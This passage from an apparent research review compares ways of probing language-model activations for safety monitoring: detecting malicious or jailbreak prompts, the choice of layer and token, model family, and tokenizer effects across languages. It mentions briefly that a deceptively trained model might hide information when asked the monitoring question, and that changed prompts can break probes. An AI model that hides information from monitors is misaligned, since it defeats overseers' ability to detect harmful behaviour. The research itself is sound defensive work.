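| Classify the message as A or B, with no explanation | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the message as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

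Asking for a meaningless "A or B" worked about as well as asking the real question. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify produces the gain, whatever the classes are. The results for length on Llama don't fit this very well, and with nine datasets some of the differences are probably noise. Still, the test for an answer "computed only when asked" needs the meaningless question as a control. If the meaningless question raises accuracy as much as the real one, the model probably hasn't computed anything specific to the property.

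A fixed ending may help simply by making the activations from different kinds of text more alike. On Gemma, a direction learned from some sources of malicious text separated a new source with an AUROC of 0.74 without the added text and 0.93 with it. On Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 or higher without it. Naming the real classes did help the probes catch more attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

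Probes that combine several tokens, whether by averaging, taking maxima or attention pooling, improved too. The gain was again smallest on Qwen, where the probes were already close to their ceiling. The method also adds little computation. The monitor saves the model's state at the end of the user's message, runs about 29 extra tokens, reads the probe and then returns to the saved state, so the reply the user receives doesn't change.

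Results for older models are less encouraging. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, added relevant questions, irrelevant questions and random words to texts for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Relevant questions didn't consistently improve the probes, and random words sometimes did. On toxicity and film reviews, every addition made GPT-2's probes worse, but for these tasks the question came before the text, and the probes averaged over the tokens of both. The three models also hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

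Anyone who adds a question to the prompt has to retrain the probe. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe scored an F1 of 0.77–0.83 on the prompt it was trained with and 0.16–0.73 on changed prompts. Meaningless padding of the same length lowered scores by a similar amount, so even a harmless extra sentence can break an existing probe. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model that learned deceptive habits in training might respond to the monitoring question by hiding information it would otherwise reveal.

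### Reading every token at every layer

A probe can also avoid choosing a token or layer in advance. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, built probes that first combine all the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers. A linear classifier makes the final decision. They tried three ways of combining:

- Direct pooling takes the mean or maximum and has only the final classifier's weights to train, about 3,000 of them.
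- Scoring attention learns a weight for each token and layer, which takes about 100,000 trained weights.
- Self-attention lets tokens, and then layers, exchange information before pooling. It has 26–35 million trained weights and is far from linear.

The table gives F1 scores for finding toxic prompts and attempts to get around safety rules in ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts.

| Probe | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
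|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 73.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| Scoring attention | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| Self-attention | 84.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 |

A classifier with 780 million weights, trained for this dataset, scored 82.2. The self-attention probes beat it on all three models, while the simplest probes scored 5 to 9 points below it. Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the improvement mainly to where the probe reads rather than its size. That explanation fits the results on Llama and Qwen, where a small set of learned weights produced most of the gain. On GPT-OSS-20B, learned weights added two points and the large probe added another seven, so size or nonlinearity seems to matter more there.

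On WildGuardMix, a larger and more varied safety dataset, the gap was smaller. Direct pooling on Llama-3.2-3B scored 82.8, self-attention 88.6, and WildGuard, a dedicated model with seven billion weights, 88.9. Direct pooling did badly on a different dataset. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored only 53.3 on ToxicChat, compared with 72.9 for self-attention and 70.8 for WildGuard.

For sentiment, the probes were much more accurate than prompting the same model. The next table gives accuracy on film reviews (IMDB), short review snippets (SST-2) and messages labelled with one of several emotions. All rows except RoBERTa use Llama-3.2-3B. The figures for prompting, RoBERTa and the one-layer classifier come from an earlier study.

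| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, immediate answer | 77.6% | 84.0% | 44.6% |
| Prompted, written reasoning first | 91.5% | 93.1% | 56.1% |
| Direct pooling | 94.1% | 92.3% | 69.2% |
| Scoring attention | 95.1% | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| Self-attention | 95.2% | 95.4% | 87.7% |
| Small classifier on one chosen layer | 95.8% | 95.9% | 82.2% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa Large | 94.3% | 96.0% | 84.2% |

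A small classifier on one well-chosen layer distinguished positive from negative reviews as well as self-attention over all layers did. Pooling across layers may have hurt the simplest probe's performance, since it mixes in early layers that contain little information about sentiment. Classifying emotions was harder, and the learned weights added 15 points on that task.

The prompted model's poor results partly reflect a lack of labelled examples. The probes learned from thousands of them, including how the dataset's labels distinguish one emotion from another. The same problem affects *Structured but Silent* (2026), in which a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified the capabilities that a query requires. The probe got all three parts of the label right for 94.0% of queries, compared with 68.0% for the model itself after seeing four examples. But a classifier that only counted words scored 83.3%,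 so more than half of the probe's lead could be achieved without activations. On queries with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.5% and the word counter to 38.6%, which is better evidence that the activations add something.

Probes don't always beat a full language model, as Google's cyberattack probes and McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes showed. A linear probe seems most likely to outperform the full model when the property is simple, the labels follow a particular convention, and many examples are available.

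### How deep to read

Many researchers take activations from the last layer by default. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested that choice on nine models and 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each text and trained linear probes at many depths and at eight points within each layer.

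Their best fixed choice was the input to the MLP 60% of the way through the model. This input is a rescaled copy of the residual stream, taken after attention. The table gives average accuracy over the 24 tasks.

| Model | Last layer, residual stream | 60% depth, residual stream | 60% depth, rescaled copy | Best of all places tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | 56.1% | 57.6% | 58.1% |
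| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | 56.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama3 3B | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.1% | 61.3% |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma3 1B | 59.1% | 59.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma3 4B | 60.9% | 61.7% | 63.1% | 63.8% |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

The rescaled copy at 60% depth beat the last layer by 2.4 points on average. Moving to 60% depth without switching to the rescaled copy gained only about half a point, and in the smallest Llama it lost one point. Advice to read at 60% depth is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the rescaled copy. Rescaling may help because tokens with unusually large activations dominate a plain average, and rescaling evens them out. If so, it would help less for a probe that reads one token.

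Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% depth after seeing the results on the same models and tasks, so the gain on new ones may be a little smaller. The best depth differed by family, at around 70% for Qwen3 and 50% for Llama3 and Gemma3. For a new model, 60% is a reasonable first guess if there is no validation data to search for the best depth.

A larger model also isn't always better for probing. In the table, the smallest Gemma did as well as a Qwen model with eight times as many weights. The tasks cover many languages, so this result may reflect the families' multilingual training more than their designs.

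### Model size and model family

The widest comparison of models concerns grammar, which is an imperfect proxy for meaning because whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't determine whether it is true or clear. But like the other properties, grammar often depends on how several words fit together.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained difference-of-means probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. The probes used only the last layer's activations at the final punctuation mark. Li and Kim then tested them on 67 datasets, each covering one grammatical pattern, such as subject-verb agreement. A probe passed a test if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points.

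The share of tests passed ranged from 13.4% (9 of 67) in Pythia-14m to 94.0% (63 of 67) in Qwen3-14B. A probe could pass a test with only 56% accuracy. Qwen3-14B is also a thousand times the size of Pythia-14m, so the range is weak evidence about which family is better. In a second experiment, with probes trained on one grammatical pattern and tested on others, Llama-3.1-8B came first with 94.4%. When the probes in that experiment read the final token, model size accounted for 59% of the variation between models. The rest could come from the family, the amount of training text or the choice of layer, which Li and Kim did not tune.

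They also compared the probe's scores with the model's own probabilities on pairs of sentences that differ by one error, checking how often each ranked the correct sentence higher. In small models, the probe did worse by up to 13.4 points. In larger ones, the gap closed and sometimes reversed, with the probe up to 6.9 points ahead. A weak result from a small model's probe may therefore understate what that model can do.

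In the same experiments, probes found nothing just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, as expected. At that word and at the final punctuation mark, they worked in all 25 models. Probes at the final mark passed more tests, but those that passed at the decisive word were more accurate on average. Similarly, truthfulness can be easier to read at the exact answer than at the end of the reply.

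Model families differ more clearly in practical details than in overall quality. For three kinds of failure on medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports that the best layers were 17, 15 and 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 24, 9 and 5 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The added question helped Llama and Gemma more than Qwen, and in Agarwal's benchmark the last token worked better than a random one only on Llama. A token position and layer that work on one family need rechecking on another, even if the models are the same size.

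### The same number of tokens, different amounts of text

Token counts are hard to compare across families because each tokenizer has its own vocabulary. A tokenizer usually keeps words that are common in its training text as single tokens and splits rarer ones into pieces. The average number of tokens per word, called fertility, therefore differs between families, and it differs even more between languages. According to *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the same content can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

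Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, trained sentiment probes in English and two major West African languages, Hausa and Yoruba. Native speakers wrote pairs of short messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. The researchers trained each probe on 80 messages and tested it on 120 new ones about other topics. The models were three sizes of Gemma 4, which share a tokenizer, and AfroLlama, a Llama model adapted to African languages. The Gemma accuracies in the table are averages over the three sizes.

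| Model | Language | Tokens per word | Words in 20 tokens | Accuracy, last token | Accuracy, mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | English | 1.14 | 17.6 | 97% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 | Hausa | 1.78 | 11.2 | 81% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 | Yoruba | 2.57 | 7.8 | 64% | 64% |
| AfroLlama | English | 1.14 | 17.6 | 97% | 94% |
| AfroLlama | Hausa | 2.03 | 9.8 | 90% | 87% |
| AfroLlama | Yoruba | 2.95 | 6.8 | 73% | 83% |

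Accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose. In Gemma, averaging over the whole message was no better than using the last token for Yoruba and was worse for Hausa. Reading more tokens raised AfroLlama's accuracy on Yoruba by 11 points.

Said and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether two samples of messages give the same probe direction. They split the topics in half, computed a difference-of-means direction from each half and measured the cosine similarity between the two directions at the last token. The similarity was 0.74–0.87 in English but only 0.10–0.40 in Yoruba. Because the Yoruba directions differ so much between samples, using more labelled Yoruba messages might raise accuracy more than using extra tokens from the same messages.

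### Tokenization or training data?

Languages whose words split into many tokens usually also have little training text, so a correlation can't show which of the two makes probes worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared fertility, the number of tokens per word, with accuracy on questions for ten models in five subjects. Higher fertility went with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, 24 of them statistically significant, but the paper notes that the amount of training data could explain part of this.

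The AfroLlama results are weak evidence against tokenization as the main cause. AfroLlama splits Hausa and Yoruba into more tokens than Gemma does, yet its probes were about nine points more accurate in both languages when they read the last token. Extra training in these languages is a plausible explanation, but the two models also differ in other ways, and Said and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

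Evidence from more languages supports the same conclusion. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* measures the distance between Qwen3-32B's activations when it acts as its usual assistant and when it plays a character, in 31 languages. The distance was larger in languages with more text on the web (rank correlation 0.90), and the trend held after the researchers controlled for tokenizer fertility. The study measured the strength of one direction rather than a probe's accuracy, but a weak direction is generally harder to detect.

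The best way to isolate the tokenizer is to change nothing else. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, did this by training language models with 54 tokenizers on the same mixture of 31 languages. They measured how well each model predicted text in bits per byte,

−log₂ p(text) / number of bytes

where p(text) is the probability the model gives to the text, and lower is better. Unlike an average per token, this doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

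Language accounted for 99.4% of the variation in these scores, leaving very little for the tokenizer. That figure exaggerates the role of training data because it includes every difference between languages, such as how many bytes their letters take up. Within a language, the tokenizer did affect the scores, and its effect tended to be larger for languages with less training text. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training made predictions worse in every case.

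However, giving small languages a bigger share of the tokenizer's training text made the language model's predictions in those languages worse, especially when the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. So a larger share of the tokenizer's vocabulary isn't enough to make up for a language's lack of training text.

Scarce training data looks like the larger cause, and tokenization seems to make things somewhat worse for the languages with the least data. However, none of these experiments measures how the tokenizer affects a probe. Training sentiment probes on Meister and colleagues' 54 models would measure this directly, because the models differ only in their tokenizers.

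A token budget means little unless readers know how much text it covers, so papers should report words or bytes beside tokens. Words are easier to picture, but they are harder to count in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between them. Bytes work for any language, although in UTF-8 a Russian letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. The fairest way to compare languages is to use translations of the same sentences and report what share of each sentence the probe reads.

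With Gemma's tokenizer, a monitor's rolling window of ten tokens covers about nine words of English but only four of Yoruba, so a window tuned on English may be too short to contain a whole request in Yoruba.
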